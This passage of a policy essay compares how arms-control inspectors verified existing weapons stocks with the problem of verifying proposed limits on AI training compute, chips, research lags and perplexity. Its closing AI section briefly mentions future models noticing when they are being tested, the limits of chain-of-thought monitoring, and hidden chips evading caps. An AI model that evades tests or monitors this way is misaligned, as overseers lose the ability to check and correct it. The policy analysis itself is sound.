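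Inspectors had also visited relevant sites without recognising them. In 1992 they asked to see Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari Desert, where they found a metal building with a concrete floor and heard that the air force used it as a store and workshop. They correctly reported no evidence of nuclear testing there, since South Africa had never tested a device, but the site had two deep shafts that engineers had dug for nuclear tests in the 1970s. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Said to Consider Plan to Buy S. Africa Uranium* reported that by February 1993, after some 80 inspections, the director of the CIA still had "some concerns about the accuracy" of the declaration.

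On 24 March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. The day before, officials had finished destroying most of the secret documents about the programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency then brought in weapons experts. They traced the enriched uranium from the enrichment plant to the weapons workshops and back, matched serial numbers on surviving parts against logbooks, and inspected storage vaults. They also watched workers fill the nuclear test shafts in the Kalahari with sand and concrete.

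Meanwhile, inspectors went back through thousands of the enrichment plant's records, including those from periods when it had been shut down. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (September 1993) reported that the discrepancy was now much smaller, and that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the plant could have produced only about as much highly enriched uranium as South Africa had declared. By then the agency had carried out 22 missions and more than 150 inspections in just under two years.

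A similar discrepancy remained at a second plant, which made only fuel for power stations. Nobody could trace the natural and depleted uranium in the experimental devices, because the weapons makers had treated it as ordinary metal and kept no records. An IAEA official acknowledged the "difficulty, indeed impossibility, of giving categorical statements" in this kind of work.

The agency took much longer to reach its final conclusion. In 2011, Minty told the agency's board on South Africa's behalf that the agency had taken "nearly 18 years" to conclude that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use (*Statement by Ambassador Abdul Samad Minty*). He cited this as a sign of how thorough the inspectors were, and urged the board not to rush to conclusions about Iran. The figure makes the work seem slower than it was. The agency draws that conclusion only for countries where the Additional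 Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, is in force, and according to Heinonen, South Africa adopted the protocol only in 2002.

South Africa was about as favourable a case as inspectors could hope for. It had given up its weapons by choice, and after 1993 the government let inspectors see everything they asked for. Even so, they depended on old records that happened to survive. Kelley's first lesson for future inspectors is that nobody should destroy evidence before it can be thoroughly analysed. This can conflict with keeping bomb designs out of the wrong hands. The inspectors told South Africa to destroy the remaining drawings and parts that revealed the design, and to keep its archive for only three more months.

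### Weapons that the baseline missed

Other governments left things out of their declarations or made sure they wouldn't have to include them. Outsiders learned of the gaps in several ways, but Syria was the only case in which inspectors were mainly responsible for discovering them.

In November 1990, 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty, which limited tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Each country had to declare how many it held at the time of signature. During the talks, the Soviet Union had moved more than 50,000 tanks, armoured vehicles and guns east of the Urals, where the treaty would not apply.

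Moving the weapons beyond the Urals broke no treaty, because the treaty did not yet exist. Western governments could follow the movement by satellite, and Soviet officials acknowledged it. But it meant that the Soviet Union would have to destroy far fewer weapons than Western negotiators had expected. The Soviet Union also transferred some army units to the navy and claimed that their equipment was exempt. Western governments held up ratification until June 1991, when the Soviet Union agreed to count those units and separately promised to destroy or convert about 14,500 of the weapons beyond the Urals.

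The treaty survived, and its members destroyed more than 50,000 pieces of equipment by the end of 1995. Inspectors checked the declarations in the second half of 1992, but they could not have discovered the loophole because the equipment had left the treaty area two years earlier. With an earlier cut-off date, the figures might have included that equipment. The INF Treaty used a date five weeks before signature, although a government that expects talks can always try to move its weapons even earlier.

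The INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy its SS-23s, missiles with a range of about 500 kilometres. FAS recounts that American inspectors visited former Soviet missile bases in Czechoslovakia during the 1988 baseline period, and that a Colonel Abrosimov declared that the country had "completely fulfilled all commitments". But the Soviet Union had already supplied more than 70 SS-23s to the armies of Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Bulgaria without telling the Americans.

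In 1990, after the communist governments had fallen, East Germany disclosed that it had some of the missiles. The Soviet Union replied that it had transferred them before signing the treaty, which covered only missiles belonging to the two parties. The United States accused it of negotiating in bad faith but remained in the treaty, and the destruction of declared missiles went ahead on schedule. The United States then spent years persuading the new owners to get rid of their missiles, and Bulgaria destroyed the last ones in 2002. Inspectors had visited the countries holding the missiles in 1988 but had no right to enter the local armies' bases.

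The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires each new member to declare its chemical weapons within 30 days and then destroy them under inspection. Libya joined in 2004, soon after Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical programmes. It declared about 25 tonnes of mustard gas, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verified the stock.

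After rebels overthrew Gaddafi in 2011, the new authorities found several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard gas that he had never declared. They reported the shells to the OPCW, whose inspectors added them to the inventory, and Libya finished destroying all its filled munitions in early 2014. The convention worked fairly well in this case because the new government wanted to comply. But the OPCW had relied on an incomplete declaration for more than seven years, and it was corrected only because Gaddafi was overthrown.

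In August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus, Syria. The United States threatened air strikes, and within weeks Syria had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under a deal between the United States and Russia. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. By mid-2014, an international operation had shipped them out of the country during the civil war.

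The OPCW then tried to find out whether the declaration was complete. Its inspectors found traces of nerve agents and related chemicals at places where Syria had reported none. Syrian officials repeatedly changed their explanations and amended the declaration, but left most of the questions unresolved. In theory, another member could have demanded a challenge inspection of any site in the country, but none did.

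In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. Investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible and concluded that a main ingredient had very probably come from its original stockpile, which it was supposed to have given up entirely. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but Bashar al-Assad's government never gave a full account. Inspectors could begin working with cooperative officials only after his government fell in December 2024. The OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have been connected with the chemical weapons programme, about four times as many as Assad's government had declared.

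## What happened when accounting for existing stocks was made a condition?

Under the INF Treaty and START I, governments agreed on a limit before inspectors counted anything. In other cases, a government refused to go further until another accounted for its past or accepted better checks. The United States eventually got the checks it wanted on Soviet nuclear tests, but the treaty limiting those tests took 16 years to enter into force. Talks on ending the production of bomb material have been stuck for three decades, partly over existing stocks. North Korea never fully accounted for its past nuclear work and now has nuclear weapons. The United States and its partners accepted partial answers from Iran and went ahead with a deal.

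### The Threshold Test Ban

In the spring of 1974, an American delegation flew to Moscow expecting a few days of technical talks about limiting the size of underground nuclear tests. They stayed five weeks and negotiated the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed on 3 July. It banned tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb.

Each country would have to measure the other's explosions from thousands of kilometres away. A seismograph records how much the ground shook, but the same bomb shakes hard rock and soft rock differently. So the negotiators agreed that each government would hand over the true size and location of some of its earlier tests, with details of the rock at its test sites. Seismologists could then compare a new explosion with an old one of known size. This was a small accounting for past tests, but Ifft, who was deputy head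 of the American delegation, explains in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that the exchange was due only when the two governments ratified the treaty.

The United States didn't ratify, partly because critics doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough. As a result, it never received the figures that would have improved the measurements. In 1976, each government promised to respect the limit anyway, and for the next 14 years the limit operated without the checks that both governments had called essential.

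American officials put the uncertainty of their seismic estimates at about a factor of two, so a test that looked like 150 kilotons might have been 75 or 300. Newspaper columnists received leaks alleging that the Soviet Union was cheating, and in 1984 the Reagan administration reported a "likely violation". British seismologists, who accounted better for the hard rock under the Soviet site, calculated smaller explosions. According to Ifft, American specialists argued with them for years before accepting that the British figures were more accurate. He writes that, as far as he knows, it is still unclear whether the Soviet Union ever broke the limit.

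From 1983, Reagan's officials wanted to measure large Soviet nuclear tests on site. They preferred a method called CORRTEX, which uses a cable in a hole drilled near the one holding the bomb. The explosion's shock wave crushes the cable, and technicians use the wave's speed to calculate how powerful the explosion was. American technicians would have to work a few metres from a secret device at one of the most closed places in the Soviet Union. Soviet officials refused to reopen the treaty's terms and said that the United States should ratify what it had signed.

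Many supporters of arms control also disliked the American approach, because they wanted a ban on all tests and thought arguing over the 1974 treaty would delay it. Reagan did use the treaty to delay a ban. When Gorbachev pressed for a complete ban in 1986, Reagan replied that they should first solve the verification problems and then discuss how to limit and ultimately end testing, and Gorbachev agreed.

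### The Joint Verification Experiment

Specialists from the two countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats. They proposed settling the argument over measurement methods by testing them on real explosions, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. On 17 August 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September Americans measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. Each team measured both seismically from a distance and from a few metres away, and they shared the results, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*.

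According to a White House statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988), the United States hoped to give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept CORRTEX as a routine method, so that both governments could ratify. The Soviet explosion was also a test of the cheaper alternative, seismic measurement. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989) used seismic records to calculate a yield of 113 kilotons, within the planned range of 100 to 150.

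The experiment tested methods before ratification, and neither government had to reveal how many weapons it held. Before either government had to grant permanent access to its test site, it learned what the other's technicians would need to do there. Both sides had equal access, which made the arrangement easier for Soviet officials to defend at home.

The two governments agreed on new verification terms in June 1990. Each could measure the other's tests above 50 kilotons on site, send inspectors to those above 35, and use three seismic stations on the other's territory. The Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to none, according to The Reagan Vision's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)*, and it entered into force on 11 December.

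The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test seven weeks earlier, so the Americans never got to use their new rights at a Soviet explosion. Soviet teams monitored two American tests before the United States stopped testing in 1992. The long delay did less damage than it might have because both governments had promised in 1976 to keep to the limit, and probably did, at least roughly.

### Stocks of bomb material

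Fissile material is the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that makes a nuclear explosion possible. In 1993, the United Nations General Assembly called for a treaty to ban its production for weapons. The job of negotiating the treaty went to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which now has 65 members and decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The members asked a Canadian ambassador, Gerald Shannon, to find terms on which talks could begin.

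The main argument was over material that states had already made, according to UNIDIR's *Understanding Disarmament* (2023). Pakistan, Algeria, Iran and Egypt wanted the mandate to cover stocks explicitly. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, joined by India, replied that the General Assembly had asked only for a ban on new production. The Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995) explains that most other members also wanted to deal with stocks, but gave way because they feared that insisting would prevent any treaty.

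*Report of Ambassador Gerald E. Shannon of Canada on Consultations* (Shannon, 1995) therefore proposed a mandate worded only as a ban on "production". It added that any delegation could still raise past production once talks had started. Each government could keep its own interpretation, as with the wording that McCloy and Zorin agreed on in 1961.

This got the mandate adopted, but it did not produce a treaty. The negotiating committee did not meet in 1995. A committee met for a few weeks in 1998, but the Conference failed to renew it the following year. In 2009 the members, including Pakistan, adopted a work programme that included negotiations on the treaty, but Pakistan then prevented them from carrying it out. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (2009) published a draft "Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty", with "Cutoff" in brackets because governments still disagreed about whether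 the treaty should do more than cut off production.

Invented numbers can illustrate Pakistan's objection. Suppose India has enough material for 400 bombs and Pakistan enough for 250. If both stop producing, India keeps its lead permanently, and inspectors make sure that Pakistan can't catch up. In a 2025 statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, Pakistan called a treaty that ignored existing stocks a "non-starter" and said its main supporters were the few states that would give up nothing by signing. There is some truth in this, since the United States, Russia, Britain and France stopped producing material for weapons long ago, after making far more than they needed. China has not declared that it has stopped. American diplomats raised this at the Conference in 2026, according to *Strat View 2026* (2026), published by CISS, a Pakistani research institute.

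India and Pakistan have fairly similar numbers of finished nuclear weapons. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that tracks arsenals, estimated that India had about 190 warheads and Pakistan about 170 in January 2026, according to The Tribune's *India, Pakistan developing new nuclear weapon delivery systems* (2026). Pakistan worries more about the material India could still turn into bombs. In 2008, the countries that control nuclear exports allowed India to buy reactor fuel abroad even though it had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistani officials argue that foreign fuel lets India save its own uranium for weapons. In 2026, Mazhar Jamil, an adviser to Pakistan's nuclear command, called for an end to this exemption, according to Arab News' *Pakistan nuclear adviser warns India may be moving toward first-strike posture* (2026).

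But Pakistan also gains from the delay, so its objection may be both sincere and convenient. It is still accumulating fissile material, and SIPRI expects its arsenal to grow over the next decade.

Pakistan denies that it alone is responsible. Its ambassador pointed out that the Conference has no consensus on its other main subjects either, Dawn reported. The United States has caused difficulties too. In 2004 the Bush administration said it was "not realistically possible to verify the treaty in any meaningful way", which the Acronym Institute called a possibly fatal blow. The Obama administration reversed that position in 2009.

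Including existing stocks would make verification even harder. Inspectors needed almost two years to account for South Africa's small nuclear programme, even though the government mostly cooperated. When the United States published its plutonium accounts in 1996, they listed about 2.8 tonnes more than it had measured in storage, enough for hundreds of bombs. Most of the gap probably came from poor measurements and waste, but a rival would have to trust the United States about that.

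The talks had still not begun in August 2026, when Pakistan took over the presidency of the Conference for the last part of its annual session. According to APP's *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (2026), Pakistan's representative, Tahir Hussain Andrabi, acknowledged the "long impasse" but told members not to blame the institution for their failure to agree. Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan steps into Global Security Spotlight with UN Disarmament Presidency* listed the treaty among the old subjects for members to discuss again. Pakistan had already said in its 2025 statement that the Shannon mandate had "outlived its utility".

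### North Korea's missing plutonium

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors check its material until 1992. In its initial declaration that May, it said it had separated plutonium from reactor fuel once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams, far too little for a bomb.

Inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant and sent the dust to laboratories. Separated plutonium slowly decays into another element, americium, so the proportion of americium shows roughly when the separation took place. The samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium on several occasions. It had probably made more plutonium than it declared, and American intelligence thought it might have enough for one or two bombs.

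To find out, the IAEA wanted to examine two places where it suspected North Korea had hidden waste from the work. The government objected that they were military sites and that the agency was relying on American satellite photographs. The agency formally demanded a special inspection in February 1993. The next month North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty, but it suspended the decision in June, a day before it would have taken effect.

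In 1994 North Korea removed the fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence of how much plutonium it had made. The United States considered bombing the site, but that October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and two new power reactors. North Korea did not have to account for its past plutonium production until much of the reactor project was complete.

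The United States had accepted a limit on new production before it knew what North Korea already had. Inspectors watched the frozen plants for eight years, during which North Korea separated no plutonium there. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on enriched uranium, the other route to a bomb. The full accounting never happened, because construction of the new reactors had not got far enough to trigger it. But the freeze probably kept North Korea from making enough plutonium for dozens of weapons. A complete count of its plutonium in 1994 would not have stopped it from starting a uranium programme afterwards.

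### North Korea's declaration in 2008 and the inventory it refused

North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. In 2007, in talks with the United States, China, South Korea, Japan and Russia, it promised to disable its main nuclear site at Yongbyon and provide a "complete and correct" declaration of its nuclear programmes. It gave the Americans about 18,000 pages of operating records in May 2008, handed over the declaration in June, and blew up a cooling tower in front of television cameras.

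President Bush had said that he would remove North Korea from the American list of states that sponsor terrorism, but he held back because North Korea had not agreed on how to verify its declaration. The North Koreans complained that this was a new condition, and Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice acknowledged that the United States had brought verification forward from a later phase of the process. In August North Korea stopped disabling its plants and soon began to repair them.

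In October 2008, American officials announced that North Korea had accepted scientific sampling, and took the country off the list of state sponsors of terrorism. A month later, North Korea said it had agreed only to site visits, a review of documents and interviews with technicians. Samples had exposed its false declaration in 1992, and without them inspectors would have had trouble checking how much plutonium it had made. The six governments met in Beijing in December and failed to agree on a text. By the end of May 2009, North Korea had expelled the inspectors and tested a second nuclear weapon.

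The question came up again after Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un met in Singapore in June 2018 and signed a vague promise to work towards denuclearisation. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo pressed for a full inventory of weapons, material and sites. North Korean officials reportedly answered that this would amount to a list of targets. According to press reports, Kim also told Pompeo that while the two countries distrusted each other, the Americans wouldn't believe any list he gave them. He was probably right, because after the experience of 1992 the Americans would have compared the list with their own estimates and treated any shortfall as cheating.

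The Americans gradually postponed the demand. In November 2018, Vice President Mike Pence said that Trump would not require a list before a second summit, and in January 2019 the American envoy, Stephen Biegun, said that a full declaration would have to come before the process was complete. The Hanoi summit that February failed mainly over how much of its programme North Korea would give up in exchange for sanctions relief, not over the inventory, although the two governments also had no shared understanding of what North Korea was being asked to give up.

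### Iran's past weapons work

In November 2011, the IAEA published a long list of reasons to suspect that Iran had worked on nuclear weapons, mostly before the end of 2003. Iran said the evidence was fabricated. It refused to let inspectors visit a building at Parchin, a military base near Tehran, where the agency suspected engineers had tested explosives for a bomb.

When Iran negotiated with the United States and five other powers over its nuclear programme, some critics of the talks wanted Iran to confess fully to past work on nuclear weapons before any deal. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had publicly declared such weapons contrary to Islam, so an admission would have embarrassed him badly. Assassins had also killed several Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012, and Iranian officials feared that any scientist whom inspectors asked to interview might become a target.

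The American secretary of state, John Kerry, said in June 2015 that the United States was not fixated on what Iran had done in the past, because it already knew. Critics doubted that it knew, and argued that unless inspectors learned who had worked on the bomb and where the equipment went, they wouldn't know which people and workshops to watch later.

The negotiators separated the two problems. On 14 July 2015, Iran and the six powers concluded the nuclear deal, and on the same day Iran and the IAEA signed a timetable for dealing with the old questions.

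| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 July 2015 | Governments conclude the deal; Iran and the IAEA sign the timetable |
| 15 August 2015 | Deadline for Iran's written explanations |
| 15 October 2015 | Deadline for follow-up questions, meetings and visits |
| 2 December 2015 | The IAEA's director general issues his final assessment |
| 15 December 2015 | The agency's board closes the matter |
| 16 January 2016 | The deal's main limits take effect and many sanctions end |

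Iran had to complete its steps on the timetable before it received sanctions relief, but the relief didn't depend on whether its answers satisfied the agency. At Parchin, Iranian staff took the samples themselves while inspectors monitored them remotely. Iran had spent several years rebuilding and clearing the site, which the agency said had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there.

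The final assessment concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003 and had continued some of the work until 2009. It found no credible sign of such work after 2009. Iran had supplied little or nothing new on several questions. The board closed the matter anyway, and critics complained that Iran had learned it could give partial answers and still get its sanctions lifted.

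The checks on present stocks were much stricter. Before the sanctions ended, inspectors confirmed that Iran had removed about two thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia. Inspectors needed these figures because Iran could keep only a fixed number of centrifuges and 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. They could check compliance with those limits without knowing exactly what had happened at Parchin in 2003.

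Iran kept to the main limits until 2019, the year after Trump took the United States out of the deal. Shortly before the withdrawal, Israel revealed that its agents had stolen a large archive on the weapons programme from a Tehran warehouse. The documents showed that the earlier work had been more extensive than Iran admitted, and helped lead inspectors to places where they found traces of undeclared uranium. The critics had therefore been right that the 2015 account was incomplete. But Trump also objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did not restrict missiles, so a fuller account might not have kept him in it.

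The old questions stayed open for a decade. On 12 June 2025, the agency's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations, partly because it had not explained the traces. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later bombed Iran's main enrichment sites. At a review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in May 2026, governments still couldn't agree on how to describe the problem. Negotiators dropped a reference to Iran's "non-compliance" and every mention of North Korea's weapons from the draft, but the conference failed anyway, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

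### Was the demand to blame?

The governments that refused may not have wanted the limit either, so their refusals don't prove that asking about the past ruins negotiations. North Korea may have decided long before 2008 to keep its weapons. If so, the demand for samples did little harm and revealed North Korea's position to the other governments. If North Korea was still undecided, the demand may have lost them a chance to stop further production. Outsiders can't tell which is true because they don't know what its leaders privately intended.

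The demands also differed. The Americans asked the Soviet Union to let them measure future explosions, and offered the same access in Nevada. They asked North Korea for the whole history of its programme and the location of its weapons, but offered no comparable information in return. Pakistan, as the weaker party in its rivalry with India, wants any treaty to deal with Indian stocks as well as production, and giving inspectors access to those stocks would not satisfy it.

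A well-designed request was not enough, even for the Soviet Union. Soviet officials rejected the American approach in 1983 and accepted much the same thing in 1987, after Gorbachev had come to power and decided he wanted arms agreements.

Governments still restrained some activities while these arguments continued, including large Soviet and American nuclear tests and North Korea's plutonium production. Iran accepted interim limits on enrichment in January 2014, almost two years before the agency's board closed its file on the country. As with the Partial Test Ban and SALT I, outsiders could monitor the activity each limit covered, in these cases with seismographs or inspectors at known plants.

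## Which limits on AI depend on knowing what already exists?

Proposed limits on AI differ in how much the parties have to know about existing models and chips. Limits on nuclear weapons differed in the same way. Governments had to count missiles to enforce a limit on them, but they could ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere without knowing how many bombs existed. Many of the AI proposals are called "pacing", and the policy writer Anton Leicht complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody knows what the word means in practice.

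| Limit | What the parties must know at the start | Would a hidden model defeat it? | Would hidden chips defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a particular use | Very little | No more than a declared one | No |
| Cap on training compute | Whether anyone has a large undeclared stock of chips | Not directly, but it makes the cap less useful | Yes, if there are enough |
| Cap on total chips | How many chips each party has | No | Yes |
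| Cap on capability | How capable the best existing models are, on one scale | Yes, if it is already above the cap | Only if they can train such a model |
| Limit on AI improving AI | Which models exist, how old they are, and what computing could run them | Yes | Yes |

### Uses and chips

If two governments agree that no AI system may launch a nuclear weapon without a human decision, neither needs a list of the other's models, because the rule applies equally to a model from 2023 and one from 2028. A government could break the rule using either a declared or an undeclared model. The hard part is finding out what happens inside a command centre, and counting chips doesn't help with that. Knowing who has copies of a capable model's weights would, however, help with a ban on using AI to design biological weapons, since anyone with a copy might break it.

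A cap on total chips depends on the starting count. If each country may have five million AI chips and one declares five million but hides another million, it is over the limit from the first day. As with missiles, a small error matters less when the total is large, so 50,000 hidden chips would make little difference. The parties could instead restrict only new chips and accept not knowing the total. A hidden model would not break either rule, and its owner would still need chips to run it.

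### How many hidden chips would defeat a training cap?

A cap on training compute can still work if some chips are hidden. Suppose the cap is 10^27 FLOP for any new training run, and a government has an undeclared stock of chips that each peak at 10^15 operations a second, roughly the rating of an NVIDIA H100. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data or for one another, so assume each achieves 40% of its peak, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

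| Hidden chips | Operations per second | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 8 × 10^18 | 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, about four years |
| 200,000 | 8 × 10^19 | 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, about 145 days |

Four years is far longer than a developer would normally train a model. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months aren't economically worthwhile. To reach the cap in nine months, the government would need a little over 100,000 hidden chips. It might tolerate a slower run if it knew its rivals were obeying the cap, but its chips would still age while everyone's training methods improved.

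To make this cap work, inspectors would therefore have to rule out a hidden stock of roughly 100,000 chips, but they would not have to find every chip. The world already had millions of relevant chips by 2024. A lower cap would be harder to protect. If the cap were 10^26 FLOP, the 20,000 chips would need only 145 days to reach it. Some existing models would also exceed a cap that low. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

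The calculation leaves out what the same chips can do with a strong model that already exists. Producing one token (a word or part of a word) takes very roughly two operations for each weight the model uses. If the model uses 100 billion weights per token and the chips achieve only 5% of their peak, the 20,000 chips could produce about five million tokens a second, enough for 100,000 copies of the model each writing 50 tokens a second. The 5% figure is low because running a model tends to use chips less efficiently than training does. The copies could start as soon as someone loaded the weights.

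The government could also fine-tune the model, which may take a small fraction of the computing used to train the original. This run would stay well below the cap unless the rule also counts the original computing. Early in 2025, Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws aimed at large training runs would miss gains from "reasoning", where a model does more computing at the time of use. He also cited growing evidence that progress in pretraining might be stalling. OpenAI's report of a steep improvement in pretraining in 2026 weakens that second point, but a compute cap still misses the gains from reasoning.

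### Limits on AI that improves AI

Some proposals would restrict how quickly developers can use one model to build the next. Anthropic's chief executive published principles for AI legislation in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). They include a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days to keep a model from creating its own successor without human involvement, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. The AI Futures Project suggests a longer lag, which would let companies use a model for AI research only nine months or more after it finished training. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a LessWrong post (elifland and romeo, 2026), also describes a "freeze", which would bar any model above a set capability level from helping with AI research.

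Enforcing a lag between when a model finishes training and when it can be used for research requires a complete list of models and the dates they finished training. Otherwise, a company could use an undeclared model for research the day it was ready, or pass off a new model as an old one.

Another approach, proposed by Larsen and Dean (2026) in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, is for companies to use no more than 15% of their computing to make AI more capable, and the rest for things like serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that starting in January 2027 would add a year before an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress driven by AI systems doing AI research.

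Checking a percentage limit requires an accurate total. Suppose a company declares a million chips and uses 150,000 of them for this research, exactly 15%. If it secretly has another 100,000 and uses them all for this research too, the real figure is 250,000 out of 1.1 million, or about 23%.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any limit short of shutting off the chips requires a verified inventory of computing, because a company could otherwise obey the rule on the chips its auditors can see and break it on the others. He includes rules that don't mention chips, such as the lag, because a company could run a forbidden model on hidden machines. He describes his confidence as medium. His conclusion seems too strong for a training cap of 10^27 FLOP, since a few thousand hidden chips couldn't reach that total in any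 useful time. It is more convincing for limits on AI research, where even a modest stock of hidden chips could run many copies of a current model.

### Pachocki's proposal

A cap on capability requires a way to measure the capability of existing models. The AI Futures Project suggests using a composite of many tests, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its most ambitious option is to cap risk directly, for example at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as estimated by assessors with employee-level access to each company.

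On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed a simpler measure, the log-perplexity of the base model, which is the model after pretraining. He chose this stage because he thinks pretraining creates a model's underlying intelligence, and later techniques such as reinforcement learning draw it out.

To calculate this, developers give the model text they kept out of its training data. At each point they record the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. They then take the negative logarithm of each probability and average the results. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would score about 0.69, using natural logarithms. The percentages below come from applying that calculation in reverse to OpenAI's figures.

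| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability for the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | New capabilities that he can't predict |

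Pachocki expects current methods of checking models to work less well in the 0.68–0.70 window, partly because models will be better at noticing that someone is testing them. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when the 0.76 model began solving them one after another. Pachocki also worries that something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, and he thinks work on monitoring probably wouldn't keep up.

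He wants developers to agree on how to test such models, and how to challenge the safety arguments for them, by the time anyone first uses one. He also proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone. One example he gives of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers check the reasoning a model writes down for signs of trouble. The developers would then set further limits in the same way.

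The window is a forecast, and Pachocki didn't propose it as the first limit. Business Standard noted that he gave neither a figure nor a starting date for that limit. The forecast also has a fairly weak basis, because it extrapolates from one company's models and Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have known beforehand which capabilities would appear at which score.

### Putting existing models on one scale

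OpenAI calculated its scores on a fixed snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times. Other companies can't normally use that test, and even if they could, their scores might not be comparable. Each developer has a tokenizer, a program that cuts text into tokens, and some tokenizers produce shorter tokens than others. Shorter tokens are easier to predict, so a model that uses them gets a lower score per token without being any better.

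A test file of one million bytes holds roughly one million characters of English text. Company A's tokenizer averages 4 bytes per token, so it splits the file into 250,000 tokens. Its model has an average loss of 0.80 per token, for a total of 200,000. Company B's tokenizer averages 3.2 bytes per token, so it splits the file into 312,500 tokens. Its model has an average loss of 0.64 per token, also for a total of 200,000. Both models have a loss of 0.20 per byte, so they predict the file equally well. But a limit that forbids losses below 0.70 per token would stop Company B and let Company A continue.

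The policy researcher David Manheim raised this problem on the day of the proposal, in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic much closer to any limit. Several OpenAI employees quickly replied that they weren't making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. It is easy, since it only requires dividing by bytes instead of tokens. But Manheim also questioned OpenAI's good faith, because he thought a company seeking a common rule shouldn't leave its competitors to explain why the rule needs correcting.

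Dividing by bytes doesn't correct for differences in training data. A model trained on a lot of code will tend to predict code well, and Toby Ord objected that OpenAI trained its recent models with more focus on code than its older ones. This may not matter much. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested the base models behind 19 publicly available reasoning models on web text, code and a miscellaneous set, and found that scores on the three were strongly correlated.

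Microsoft avoided both problems because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use OpenAI's test. It reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, about the same as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Other developers would first need a common test, which the AI Futures Project's researchers think a third party could produce fairly easily. The developers would then have to run it on their existing models, including unreleased ones. Otherwise they might agree on a limit that one of them had already passed. If the limit covered only new models, that developer could keep using a model that nobody else was allowed to build.

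### What a perplexity limit would miss

Pachocki himself lists three problems besides the difficulty of comparing companies. Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. It also doesn't reflect advances made after pretraining, such as chain-of-thought reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do without improving its score. And nobody knows the lowest possible score. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the loss can't reach zero, and as models approach the minimum, smaller improvements in the score will mean larger gains in intelligence. A slightly looser limit could then allow a much more capable model.

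In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer also emphasises the gap after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

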